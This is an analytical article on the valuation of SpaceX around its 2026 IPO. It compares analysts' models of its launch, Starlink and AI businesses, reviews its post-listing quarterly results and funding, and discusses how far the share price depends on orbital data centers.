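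Analysts usually forecast SpaceX's segments separately because its rocket and chatbot businesses have little in common. Some also write several scenarios and weight each by its probability. The total is what the operations are worth, called the enterprise value. Adding cash and subtracting debt gives the value of the shares. After the IPO, SpaceX's shares were worth about $80 billion more than its enterprise value.

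### The price compared with sales

At the offer price, SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. In *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, Morningstar analysts Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) got a multiple of 94 because they rounded the value to $1.75 trillion. They put the multiple at 22 for Meta's IPO and 12 for Google's.

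Other published ratios use different prices and revenue figures. In April, Damodaran's *To Trillion(s) and Beyond* divided the merger value of $1.25 trillion by leaked revenue of about $15.5 billion, which left out X, and got 81. Another circulated figure, 67, divides the same merger value by actual 2025 revenue. *SpaceX Update* (Granda, 2026), a PitchBook report, got 48 by dividing the value at the offer price by forecast 2026 revenue, which is twice the 2025 figure.

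Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, predicted that bullish analysts would use revenue from future years to make the price look reasonable. On his forecast, the offer price of $1.75 trillion is only about 5.5 times SpaceX's revenue in 2035. By contrast, The Financial Express reported that some investors compared SpaceX with Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers and traded at 6 times the previous year's sales. At that ratio SpaceX would be worth $112 billion, and the other 94% of the offer price has to come from growth.

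David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, worked backward from SpaceX's $1.75 trillion valuation and calculated that the company would need $1.1 trillion of revenue by 2035 to justify it (Tully, 2026, *SpaceX needs to grow at a rate no company has ever achieved*). That means growing 50% a year for a decade. Amazon, which has the highest sales of any American company, took in $742 billion over the past year.

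The revenue SpaceX needs depends on its profit margin, so Trainer's figure of $1.1 trillion is not a fixed threshold. Owens and colleagues calculated that SpaceX would need about $284 billion of operating profit in 2035 if its shares then traded at 20 times earnings. That is a 26% margin on $1.1 trillion of revenue. At the 60% margin Damodaran expects from Starlink, $473 billion of revenue would be enough, though a 60% margin across the whole company would be extraordinary.

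### Damodaran's $1.3 trillion

Damodaran's June update, *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026), values the operations at $1.22 trillion and the shares at about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 each. His April and June inputs give the following targets for 2036.

| Business | Revenue | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $70 billion | 45% | $32 billion |
| Starlink | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
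| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
| New businesses | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |

The prospectus changed his AI forecast more than his other forecasts. He doubled the revenue target from $80 billion to $160 billion because SpaceX seemed serious about selling AI to businesses. He also cut the margin from 45% to 25%, since competition and the cost of running the models were already reducing profits. His target for AI profit therefore rose only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX would have to invest far more to earn it. This is a useful corrective to the $28.5 trillion market estimate, because a larger market adds little value if it is expensive to serve.

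Starlink and launch supply about 65% of the profit in the table, and AI about 25%. The "new businesses" are a rough allowance for speculative ventures. In April, Damodaran's examples were space travel, broadband that could compete with cable, and a stronger Grok. DeChesare wrote in *SpaceX IPO Update* that the allowance in the June model was $100 billion of revenue and included orbital data centers and lunar tourism. Even if all of that revenue came from orbital data centers, they would supply less than a fifth of the profit. Their share of the value would probably be smaller still, because this revenue did not start growing until after 2032 in Damodaran's April model.

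DeChesare's own model has about half as much revenue in 2036 as Damodaran's ($211 billion against $420 billion) and nothing from orbit. He objected that Damodaran did not check his totals against figures such as the number of Starlink subscribers they would require. He also criticized the lack of scenarios, which is a little harsh because Damodaran ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs in April. The median valuation was $1.29 trillion, and $1.75 trillion was within the range.

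Cape Fear Advisors pointed out another weakness in Damodaran's valuation, which assumes no chance that SpaceX fails. He had used a failure probability of 5% for Uber and 20% for WeWork before their planned IPOs, partly because they depended on outside money, as SpaceX does. But with his other settings unchanged, each percentage point of failure probability would subtract only $6.1 billion from the value of the operations, so a 10% chance of failure would lower it by about 5%.

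### Morningstar's three scenarios

Owens and colleagues valued SpaceX at $63 a share, or about $830 billion. Launch and Starlink contribute about $40 per share, cash minus debt $6, and AI $16.50. Quartz (2026) reported their earlier valuation of $780 billion, with $611 billion for launch and Starlink and $170 billion for AI.

The AI estimate is an average of three scenarios. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, a basic version that works.

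| Scenario | Probability | Orbital capacity in 2035 | AI revenue in 2035 | Value of AI | SpaceX per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 7% | 11.6 gigawatts | $253 billion | $1,370 billion | $154 |
| MVP | 50% | 2.4 gigawatts | $75 billion | $284 billion | $70 |
| No Go | 43% | None | $8 billion | −$82 billion | $41 |

Multiplying each value by its probability gives $96 billion for Moonshot, $142 billion for MVP and minus $35 billion for No Go, which add up to $203 billion. Moonshot has only a 7% chance but accounts for almost half the value of the AI business and about $7.50 of the $63 share price. Doubling its probability and lowering No Go's by the same 7 percentage points would add $102 billion, or about $8 a share.

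That investor would still value the shares far below the $135 offer price. Owens and colleagues calculated that arriving at the offer price requires assuming a 77% chance of the Moonshot scenario, a 23% chance of the MVP scenario and no chance of failure. If success at the MVP level were certain, a share would be worth $70.

Morningstar's scenarios imply a 57% chance that orbital data centers work. The 7% excludes the MVP scenario, in which they also work and bring in $47 billion a year by 2035. The 57% is generous, given how cheap both the rocket and the satellites would have to become. Google's researchers expected launch prices to reach a competitive level only in the mid-2030s.

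The schedule may also be optimistic. Granda tracked 51 of SpaceX's past commitments. Of the 41 with a known outcome, the company eventually met 66%, but only 17% on time. Late deliveries were delayed by an average of 2.2 years. At Morningstar's discount rate of 9.3%, a two-year delay in all of a project's cash flows lowers its value by about 16%.

The Moonshot arithmetic also contains an error. Owens and colleagues described about 59,000 satellites with 100 kilowatts each, which comes to 5.9 gigawatts, not 11.6. To earn the revenue they forecast, SpaceX would need about twice as many satellites, or satellites about twice as powerful.

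The forecasts for AI on the ground are a more serious problem. Subtracting orbital revenue from total AI revenue leaves about $28 billion in 2035 in both the Moonshot and MVP scenarios. In No Go, where SpaceX has only its AI business on the ground, that business earns less than $8 billion. It is hard to see why Colossus and Grok would earn less because satellites had failed. If anything, customers who could not rent computers in orbit might pay more for those on Earth.

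Restoring the missing $20 billion of revenue would add perhaps $40 billion to the No Go value, or $3 a share, assuming a 25% margin and a valuation of 20 times operating profit. That is small next to $135 a share, but it would remove about half of the apparent $82 billion loss. Some of the rest is money SpaceX would have spent on its orbital AI effort before abandoning it around 2028, so Morningstar's model does not support the claim that AI on the ground has negative value.

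In all three scenarios, Owens and colleagues also expected SpaceX to fly 340 Starship missions in 2035 and to reuse most of the hardware. So the $40 a share for launch and Starlink depends on Starship even if SpaceX never launches an AI satellite.

Part of the gap between Morningstar's and Damodaran's valuations comes from the discount rate, not from assumptions about rockets or AI. Damodaran discounted future cash at about 8.3%, a full percentage point below Morningstar's rate. In the earlier example, raising the rate by that much cut the value by a quarter. The same cut would reduce Damodaran's $1.22 trillion valuation to about $900 billion.

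### A bull case that does not need orbit

Granda, at Morningstar's subsidiary PitchBook, valued launch and Starlink at $1.5 trillion, almost three times as much as Owens and colleagues did at Morningstar. Granda compared SpaceX with similar companies, dividing their value by their sales and adjusting for growth, rather than forecasting cash flows. Granda gave SpaceX a multiple at the 90th percentile because Starlink's margins are higher than those of the telecom and satellite companies PitchBook follows. At the median multiple, launch and Starlink would be worth $482 billion, close to Morningstar's figure.

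Granda valued the AI business at almost $1.2 trillion by applying the median multiple for AI infrastructure companies. This valuation assumes revenue from renting out data centers on the ground and none from orbit. Applying median multiples to every business values SpaceX at $1.67 trillion, only about 5% below its value at the offer price.

That total depends heavily on the adjustment for growth. The median AI infrastructure company was worth 11.4 times its expected 2026 sales, which would make SpaceX's rental business worth $187 billion. Adjusting for growth raises the multiple to about 73. But SpaceX's growth in 2026 came largely from two customers renting capacity, and it cannot sustain that growth for long. Granda acknowledged that the AI premium was a bet that the compute shortage and the contracts would last.

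The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a simpler version of the argument. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $2 Trillion Underwriting Case* (2026), he based his valuation on 20 times the revenue SpaceX could earn from data centers on the ground, and treated Starlink, launch, defense contracts and orbital computing as extra. A value of $2 trillion would require $100 billion a year in revenue from those data centers.

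This is the strongest bull case because it starts with a business that already has paying customers, though others arrived at much larger numbers. The $100 billion in revenue is achievable. At the prices in the June contracts, SpaceX could earn it with two to three gigawatts of computing capacity, and it had about one gigawatt in May. At the lower price Morningstar expects for computing in orbit, about $19 billion per gigawatt, it would need around five.

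The multiple of 20 times revenue is much harder to defend. At Damodaran's AI margin of 25%, $100 billion of revenue produces $25 billion of operating profit, so a value of $2 trillion would be 80 times that profit. The company must also keep replacing its chips, and its customers can leave on 90 days' notice.

### What the underwriters expected

Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter, forecast revenue of $474 billion in 2030, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Morgan Stanley forecast $330 billion, and New Street Research, which did not underwrite the sale, expected $195 billion. Goldman's figure for 2030 is higher than Damodaran's for 2036.

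AI accounts for about two-thirds of Goldman's total revenue forecast. Stocktwits' *SpaceX's AI Revenue Could Eclipse Starlink* breaks the total into $322 billion from AI, $144 billion from Starlink and $8.3 billion from rockets. Goldman expected AI revenue of $15.6 billion in 2026 and $34.5 billion in 2027. The contracts with Anthropic and Google could largely explain those two figures. To reach $322 billion, AI revenue would then have to more than double every year for three years.

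The published figures don't show how much of the $322 billion Goldman forecast for 2030 comes from orbital data centers, but a large share is unlikely because SpaceX does not expect to deploy AI satellites before 2028. Even in Morningstar's most optimistic case, the Moonshot scenario, the entire AI business takes in only $32 billion in 2030, a tenth of Goldman's figure. Unless Goldman thought orbital data centers would grow far faster than in that scenario, it must have expected very large sales of software or of computing on the ground.

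Evercore ISI forecast an even higher $755 billion of AI revenue in 2031 and more than $1 trillion in total, Outlook Business reported. At the June contract prices, earning that much from rentals alone would take 14 to 22 gigawatts.

Research analysts at the underwriting banks could not publish price targets until July 7, when a 25-day "quiet period" ended. A price target forecasts where a share will trade in 12 to 18 months. The Daily Upside listed targets of $205 from Goldman, $225 from JPMorgan, $235 from Bank of America and $300 from Morgan Stanley. The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026) gave an average target of $236 for analysts from the banks that had sold the shares at $135.

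Cabili (2026), in *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*, pointed out that the two lead banks' price targets were $95 apart. On about 13.1 billion shares, that difference comes to $1.2 trillion, nearly as much as Damodaran thought the whole company was worth. The highest target Fortune (2026) found was $800, from Raymond James, which implies a value of more than $10 trillion.

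The same analysts expected SpaceX to need large amounts of outside funding. Morgan Stanley forecast capital expenditure of $300 billion a year by 2031 and no positive free cash flow (cash left after investment) before 2035, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX would have to raise an average of $84 billion a year from 2027 through 2034, for a total of $672 billion, or nearly eight times the IPO's proceeds. Goldman expected it to borrow about $270 billion by the end of 2030, when cash flow would turn positive.

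These forecasts bear directly on the claim that Starlink and rockets pay for AI. SpaceX's own bankers expected lenders and shareholders to pay for much of it, with Starlink's profits covering only part. The warnings are also more credible than the price targets, because they make the shares less attractive. (They are not entirely against the banks' interests, since banks earn fees for raising money.)

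### How much of the value depends on orbit

| Estimate | Starlink and launch | AI on the ground | Orbital computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | 65% of profit in 2036 | 25% | Less than 20%, combined with other new businesses | $1.3 trillion |
| Owens and colleagues | About $520 billion | −$82 billion if orbit fails | About $290 billion | $830 billion |
| Granda, at median multiples | $482 billion | $1.19 trillion, including X | None | $1.67 trillion |
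| Palihapitiya | Extra | $2 trillion | Extra | At least $2 trillion |
| Goldman, 2030 revenue | $152 billion | Part of $322 billion | Part of $322 billion | $474 billion |

Morningstar's model most clearly separates the value of orbital computing from the rest of SpaceX. It values the company at $63 a share with a chance that orbital computing succeeds and $41 if it fails, so about $22 depends on orbital computing. That is roughly a third of the total, or slightly less after correcting for the missing revenue on the ground. Damodaran's model gives only an upper limit, because he grouped orbital computing with other long shots. The value of orbital computing can't be separated out from Goldman's published forecast.

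These estimates contradict the strong form of the claim, that nobody can value SpaceX near $1.77 trillion without including data centers in orbit. Granda came within 5% of that figure and Palihapitiya exceeded it, but both applied a very high multiple to revenue from renting out computers. Damodaran and Morningstar forecast the cash SpaceX would have left after its investments, and neither reached the offer price, even with some allowance for orbital data centers.

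The claim is true within Morningstar's model, where only the Moonshot scenario exceeds $135, and that scenario requires orbital computing on a huge scale. An investor who accepts Morningstar's figures for Starlink would therefore have to expect orbital computing on that scale to justify paying $135, unless they think the compute shortage will continue for a decade.

Starlink and launch alone are worth less than the offer price implies in all of these estimates, including Granda's generous $1.5 trillion. Granda's comparisons put them above the offer price only near the top of the range, at almost $1.9 trillion with the highest growth-adjusted multiples and about $2.2 trillion at the 90th percentile without the growth adjustment. In April, Breakingviews' *SpaceX's $1.75 trln hope rests on Musk imagination* similarly found that the existing businesses, including xAI at its full merger price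 of $250 billion, accounted for little more than half of $1.75 trillion.

The price depends much more clearly on growth in AI than on orbit. Scientific American's version of the claim, which also named routine Starship flights, is better supported because Morningstar's valuation of Starlink depends on those flights too.

Damodaran saw a conflict within SpaceX's AI business. In an interview published by excessreturnspod (*Full Transcript*), he compared the company to a manufacturer that promises to win a large share of a market while renting two-thirds of its factory to its biggest competitors. He said SpaceX could succeed by renting out its computers, but in a much smaller market. An investor who adds the full value of the rentals to the full value of a successful Grok may be counting the same computers twice. Damodaran called data centers in space "almost science fiction", though he thought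 local opposition to building on the ground gave companies a reason to look for alternatives.

### Who made the estimates

The 23 banks in the offering shared about half a billion dollars in fees, Fortune reported, and five of them placed roughly 85% of the shares. Seventeen of the 23 published price targets, all above the market price at the time. The lowest, $190 from Stifel, implied a 19% gain. Damodaran had predicted in April that buy recommendations would far outnumber all others.

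A bank that sold its clients shares at $135 has an obvious reason not to tell them a month later that the shares are worth $63. It may also want to work on SpaceX's next share sale or bond issue, and the banks themselves forecast many. MoffettNathanson, a research firm, published a neutral rating and a price target of $131 a week later, according to SatNews' *MoffettNathanson Initiates Cautious “Neutral” Coverage on Post-IPO SpaceX Valuations* (2026).

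Fees can't explain all the optimism, however. According to Traders Union's *SpaceX draws bullish Wall Street coverage ahead of Nasdaq debut*, New Street published a target of $165 a share before the listing, and its upper scenario was $330 if the market grew further and SpaceX captured half of it.

Many of the banks' targets were also close together. *SpaceX* (Evans, 2026) lists targets from Citi, Goldman and UBS that all fall between $200 and $210. Analysts may have copied one another to protect their careers, since a wrong target is less damaging when others made the same mistake. They may also have used similar forecasts after hearing the same presentations from SpaceX. In either case, the 17 targets are much weaker evidence than 17 independent estimates would be.

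Short sellers have the opposite incentive. They borrow shares, sell them and profit if the price falls, so they gain from persuading others that a company is overvalued. Jim Chanos, a short seller, called SpaceX's rentals a commodity business. His argument is worth considering on its merits, but his reputation adds little to it.

Damodaran and Morningstar did not earn fees from selling the shares, which is a good reason to prefer their estimates to the banks'. But they still had to guess about the same unproven businesses. Morningstar valued Starlink and launch at $520 billion, while its own subsidiary valued them at $1.5 trillion. That gap suggests that honest disagreement could produce most of the range in valuations without any bias.

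### Few shares and automatic buyers

The market price reflects the opinions of only some of the people who have a view on SpaceX. Granda put the float, the shares available for the public to trade, at 4.2% of the total when trading began. Buyers had to compete for those shares, while most existing owners could not yet sell. Each $1 rise in the share price added $13 billion to the value of the whole company.

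Index funds did not need a view of AI to buy SpaceX, because they hold whatever shares are in their index. Nasdaq had changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. JPMorgan estimated that this would lead index funds to buy about $4.3 billion of shares, according to the Miami Herald. That is only about 5% of the $85.7 billion SpaceX sold, but traders who expected these purchases could buy first. If the purchases by funds and traders together raised the price by $5, SpaceX's market value would rise by $65 billion, even if no one had become more confident about its data centers.

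Owens and colleagues considered the shares overvalued but thought the small float and early index entry might push the price up for a time. They expected the pressure to reverse as early investors and employees became free to sell. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026), the first release after quarterly results would cover 7% of all shares, more than the IPO did. Granda calculated that almost 40% of the shares would be eligible for sale by day 180, and 98% after Musk's restrictions ended in June 2027.

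Index fund buying can't directly explain the $135 offer price, because SpaceX set the price before the funds had to buy. It matters more for the weeks after the listing, when a rising price was poor evidence that investors had accepted the case for AI. The price should become better evidence of their views as more shareholders are free to sell.

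## What results and the share price have shown since the listing

SpaceX has reported two quarters of results since it went public. Its revenue tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and about two-thirds of the increase came from AI. In its accounts, the Space segment is the rocket business and the Connectivity segment is mostly Starlink.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
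|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue: Space | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| Revenue: Connectivity | 3.26 | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Revenue: AI | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| **Revenue: total** | **4.69** | **7.81** | **14.58** |
| Operating income: Space | −0.66 | −0.54 | About 0 |
| Operating income: Connectivity | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.37 |
| Operating income: AI | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.43 |
| **Operating income: total** | **−1.94** | **−0.14** | **2.79** |
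| Capital expenditure: AI | 7.72 | 15.83 | 16.44 |
| Capital expenditure: the rest | 2.38 | 2.54 | About 3.2 |
| **Net income** | **−4.28** | **−0.54** | **4.4** |

SpaceX (2026) published the figures for the first two quarters in its August release. It reported its third-quarter results on October 20 and renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence" that day. The segment consists of the same businesses as before, Grok, X and the data centers, plus Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired by then.

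AI overtook Connectivity in revenue but not in profit. Connectivity had an operating margin of 45%, while AI's was less than 6%. That was still a large improvement for AI, which had lost $2.5 billion two quarters earlier.

Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion was $1.6 billion higher than its operating income. That is odd for a company with large debts, because interest payments normally make net income lower than operating income. The difference must have come from outside its operations, through interest it received, gains on investments, or a tax benefit.

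Interest probably explains only part of it. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, which would earn about $1 billion a quarter at 4% a year, but its interest expense was $629 million in the second quarter. That leaves more than $1 billion to be explained by investment gains or a tax benefit. The Cursor purchase could have produced a tax benefit, because American accounting rules sometimes let a company with past losses record one when it buys a business with valuable software and customer relationships. Neither investment gains nor a tax benefit would be much help in predicting future profits. "Other" items had cost SpaceX $1.9 billion in the first quarter, so operating income is the better measure of how the business is doing.

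### Where the AI revenue came from

SpaceX divides AI revenue into advertising, mainly on X, and "AI solutions and infrastructure", which covers everything else. Advertising brought in $538 million in the third quarter and everything else brought in $7.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). AI revenue grew by $5 billion from the second quarter, and advertising accounted for only 3% of the increase.

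According to the second-quarter release, new contracts to rent out computers added $1.6 billion of revenue. That leaves about $600 million for Grok, X subscriptions and everything else apart from advertising, up from $475 million in the first quarter. Grok and X subscriptions were therefore growing, but they contributed little to the jump in revenue.

Most of the rental revenue came from one customer, which SpaceX identified only as "Customer B". It supplied 19.5% of the whole company's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* concluded that Customer B was probably Anthropic, and the amount fits a contract that started in May at a reduced fee.

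SpaceX attributed the growth in the third quarter mainly to cloud contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok, but didn't give a figure for each. At the full June rate, Anthropic's contract comes to $3.75 billion over three months. Anthropic also disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments that quarter, which is the most SpaceX could have received under such terms. As a rough estimate, Anthropic probably supplied between half and two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, and between a quarter and a third of its total revenue.

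That leaves $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion for everything else except advertising. If Grok and X subscriptions stayed near $600 million, Google, Cursor and the smaller AI developer Reflection AI together brought in $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. Cursor's share of that revenue came through an acquisition. The Reuters story *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, carried by KSL, described the AI segment as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab, and these figures support that description.

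None of the revenue came from orbit. The capacity behind these results, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June, is all on the ground.

Revenue from the rentals has already passed some of the forecasts made around the IPO. Goldman Sachs expected $15.6 billion of AI revenue in 2026. SpaceX had taken in $10.9 billion by the end of September and will pass Goldman's figure if the fourth quarter matches the third. In Morningstar's scenario where orbital data centers fail, the AI business takes in less than $8 billion in all of 2035, and SpaceX took in almost that much in three months. Morningstar's valuation of $41 a share in that scenario therefore looks too low, provided the tenants stay and SpaceX can earn a decent margin from them.

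SpaceX's cloud customers are still committed for only a short time. In its August release, the company reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new cloud contracts, which counts only the period in which neither side can cancel. The Anthropic and Google contracts alone had a headline value of about $74 billion.

The AI segment also faces a large increase in depreciation. SpaceX spent $40 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026 and has yet to record most of it as an expense. Spread over five years, that spending would add $2 billion a quarter in expenses, nearly five times the segment's third-quarter operating income. The actual increase should be smaller, because some of the buildings will last longer than five years and some of the chips were already in use, so their depreciation is already being recorded. But AI revenue still has to keep rising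 for the segment to stay profitable.

### Who paid for the data centers

After the August results, The Next Web repeated that Starlink was the "cash machine funding everything else". Starlink earns the most, but it also has to buy its own satellites, and SpaceX has to develop Starship.

A fair test of each segment is its earnings before depreciation minus its capital expenditure. In the first half of 2026, Connectivity earned $4.7 billion before depreciation and invested $2.7 billion, leaving $2.0 billion. Space lost $0.6 billion and invested $2.2 billion, a shortfall of $2.8 billion. Together the two segments were $0.8 billion short before any spending on AI. The AI segment invested $23.6 billion in the same period.

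SpaceX also needs Starship for its AI satellites, so one could argue that the rocket's cost shouldn't count against Starlink. Even then, the whole $2.0 billion from Connectivity would have covered less than a tenth of the AI bill.

The third quarter was better. If depreciation and employees' share awards, which SpaceX also leaves out of this measure, cost the same as in the second quarter, Space and Connectivity would have had about $0.5 billion left after their own investment. AI would have earned about $2.8 billion toward its $16.4 billion of capital expenditure. AI's own earnings would therefore have covered more of that spending than the surplus from Starlink and the rockets could, with roughly $13 billion still to come from elsewhere.

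SpaceX covered the shortfall with money it had raised. Financing brought in $100.3 billion in the first half of the year, including $85.7 billion from the IPO after fees, compared with $3.5 billion from operations. SpaceX held $100 billion at the end of June, which would last nearly two years at a shortfall of $13 billion a quarter.

SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds, its first bond issue, which it priced on June 23, eleven days after its shares began trading (SpaceX, 2026). The bonds fall due in five groups between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest, about $1.5 billion a year in total.

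Much of the bond sale replaced older debt. SpaceX planned to use the money first to repay the bridge loan it had taken out in March. Its total debt, including finance leases, rose by $16.5 billion in the first half of the year, to $39.4 billion. More than half of that increase was owed to "related parties", people or companies with ties to SpaceX. Its debt to everyone else rose by only $7.6 billion, so the bonds must have added far less than $25 billion to what it could spend on data centers.

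The bonds are the best evidence for the milder version of the funding claim, that Starlink's profits persuade others to pay for AI. They are unsecured, so the buyers were relying on SpaceX as a whole, and Connectivity was its only profitable segment at the time. Connectivity's operating income in the second quarter was 2.6 times the company's interest bill. But the buyers also knew that shareholders had just put in $85.7 billion, which would reassure a lender whatever Starlink earned.

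SpaceX also pays with new shares. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 13.58 billion shares in mid-October, about 400 million more than at the end of June. The Cursor purchase probably explains most of the increase. The purchase used no Starlink profits and very little cash, but it left existing shareholders owning slightly less of the company.

Analysts expect much more spending. Before the August results, they had forecast capital expenditure of $48.7 billion for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) described a sharp rise in those forecasts after the results. By October the forecast for 2026 was about $70 billion, and Gerut cited a forecast of $197.4 billion for 2028 from Melissa Otto of S&P Global.

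Starlink will also need more of its own money. In Otto's figures, Connectivity's capital expenditure rises from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure is more than twice the segment's annualized third-quarter operating income, so Starlink may have nothing to spare for AI unless its profits grow very quickly. It added 1.6 million subscribers in the third quarter, fewer than the 2.3 million analysts had expected, though its revenue beat their forecasts.

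Otto also expected SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The 2025 figure overstates the debt, since it matches SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of that year, which include unpaid bills and customers' advance payments. SpaceX's debt and finance leases were $22.9 billion. If the $350 billion is also total liabilities, SpaceX would borrow less than the forecast suggests, but if it is debt, debt would rise about fifteenfold rather than sevenfold.

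Musk's forecast would make all of this affordable. He told analysts in August that SpaceX would reach $1 trillion of revenue by 2030, The Next Web reported. SpaceX takes in $58 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it would have to roughly double its revenue every year for four years to reach that figure.

### Moffett's question about the customers

Craig Moffett, of the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview that the AI investment boom can last only if businesses outside the technology sector eventually pay for AI products, according to EconoTimes. He was speaking to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Those businesses do not yet appear as customers in SpaceX's accounts.

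SpaceX's known tenants are all AI developers. They can pay rent for a while with investors' money, which xAI also used to build Colossus, but investors will eventually stop funding them if their customers don't spend enough. EconoTimes noted that SpaceX does not identify its customers' industries or state how much of its AI revenue comes from outside the technology industry. It also reported the research firm Gartner's forecast that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion of AI-linked revenue.

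However, SpaceX's accounts would not show those customers even if they existed. If a hospital or an insurer pays Anthropic for Claude, and Anthropic runs Claude on Colossus, SpaceX records revenue from Anthropic. Anthropic sells to businesses in many industries, and its larger October contract suggests that this demand was real.

This reply shows that a list of SpaceX's tenants can't settle the matter and that the tenants' own revenue is the evidence to examine. But Moffett's argument is about whether spending by ordinary businesses will grow enough to support the data centers now under construction, and strong demand in 2026 doesn't show that it will.

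A shortfall would affect SpaceX sooner than most data center owners. Anthropic and Google can leave on 90 days' notice once their initial commitments end, while SpaceX's bonds come due between 2031 and 2056. This mix of short notice periods and long-term debt would serve SpaceX very well during a shortage of computing capacity but badly during a glut.

### The share price

| Date in 2026 | Price | What happened |
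|---|---|---|
| June 11 | $135 | SpaceX set the offer price |
| June 12 | $161 | Close on the first day of trading |
| Mid-June | $211 | Peak, according to Fortune |
| Late July | About $105 | Down by half from the peak |
| August 4 | $125.33 | Close before the second-quarter results |
| August 5 | About $112 | After an 11% fall |
| Around October 20 | About $146 | Third-quarter results |

Google's stock page gives a wider range, from $104.83 to $225.64, presumably because it includes trades during the day. It also shows the shares between $156 and $162 on one day after the August results. The October figure is inferred from Gerut's valuation of a gift of one share to each of America's 72 million children at about $10.5 billion.

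The fall from $211 to $105 in roughly six weeks cut the company's value by about $1.4 trillion. Nothing SpaceX announced in those weeks changed its prospects by nearly as much. The small float probably made the swing larger.

SpaceX's shares rose 9.4% on August 4 as investors waited for the company's first earnings report since the IPO, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Revenue beat forecasts by 14.6%, but the shares then fell. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the fall to capital expenditure, which was $18.4 billion when analysts had expected about $13 billion. SpaceX gave no guidance about future spending.

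The release of the results also allowed some earlier shareholders to sell for the first time, and Fortune (2026) expected the third-quarter results to free about 900 million more shares for sale. Shareholders who have waited years to sell may do so whatever the results are, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall came from worry about AI spending.

### What the price can reveal about orbit

Investors who agree on the price of a share can disagree completely about what each part of SpaceX is worth.

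The October share price of about $146 is consistent with either near-certainty that orbital data centers will succeed on a huge scale or a valuation that leaves them out. Morningstar valued a share at $154 if they succeed on a huge scale and $70 if they succeed on a modest one. Investors who accepted those values would pay $146 only if they put the chance of huge success at about 90% and ruled out failure. Granda's comparison with similar companies gave about $127 a share without any orbital computing. An investor who used that method but was slightly more optimistic about rented computers could also pay $146.

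Price changes on particular days could in principle be better evidence. If the shares jumped on good news about orbital data centers and other AI shares did not, investors must have given the plan some weight. But the effect would probably be too small to see. In Morningstar's model, moving one percentage point of probability from failure to huge success adds about $1.10 to a share. On the day recorded on Google's page, the price moved within a range of almost $6 without any such news. News would have to shift the probability by five percentage points to stand out on a day like that.

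Starship's flights are also a poor test because they matter to Starlink as well. In July, Starship's 13th flight met all its objectives and released 20 of the new Starlink satellites. The shares fell below the offer price that month. The 14th flight, in September, carried 26 more to orbit but ended hours early because of an engine problem. SpaceX estimated that this launch added about ten times as much Starlink capacity as a Falcon 9 launch, so an investor who bought shares because of it might have been thinking only of internet service.

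The FCC's approval of the satellite constellation on November 25 is the clearest case because it concerned only the AI satellites. But many investors probably expected the approval, in which case the share price already reflected it. It also came during a sharp fall in AI shares, so that day's change in SpaceX's share price would be informative only after subtracting the change in other AI companies' shares.

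The August results remain the clearest case of news moving the shares, and that news was about spending on data centers on the ground.
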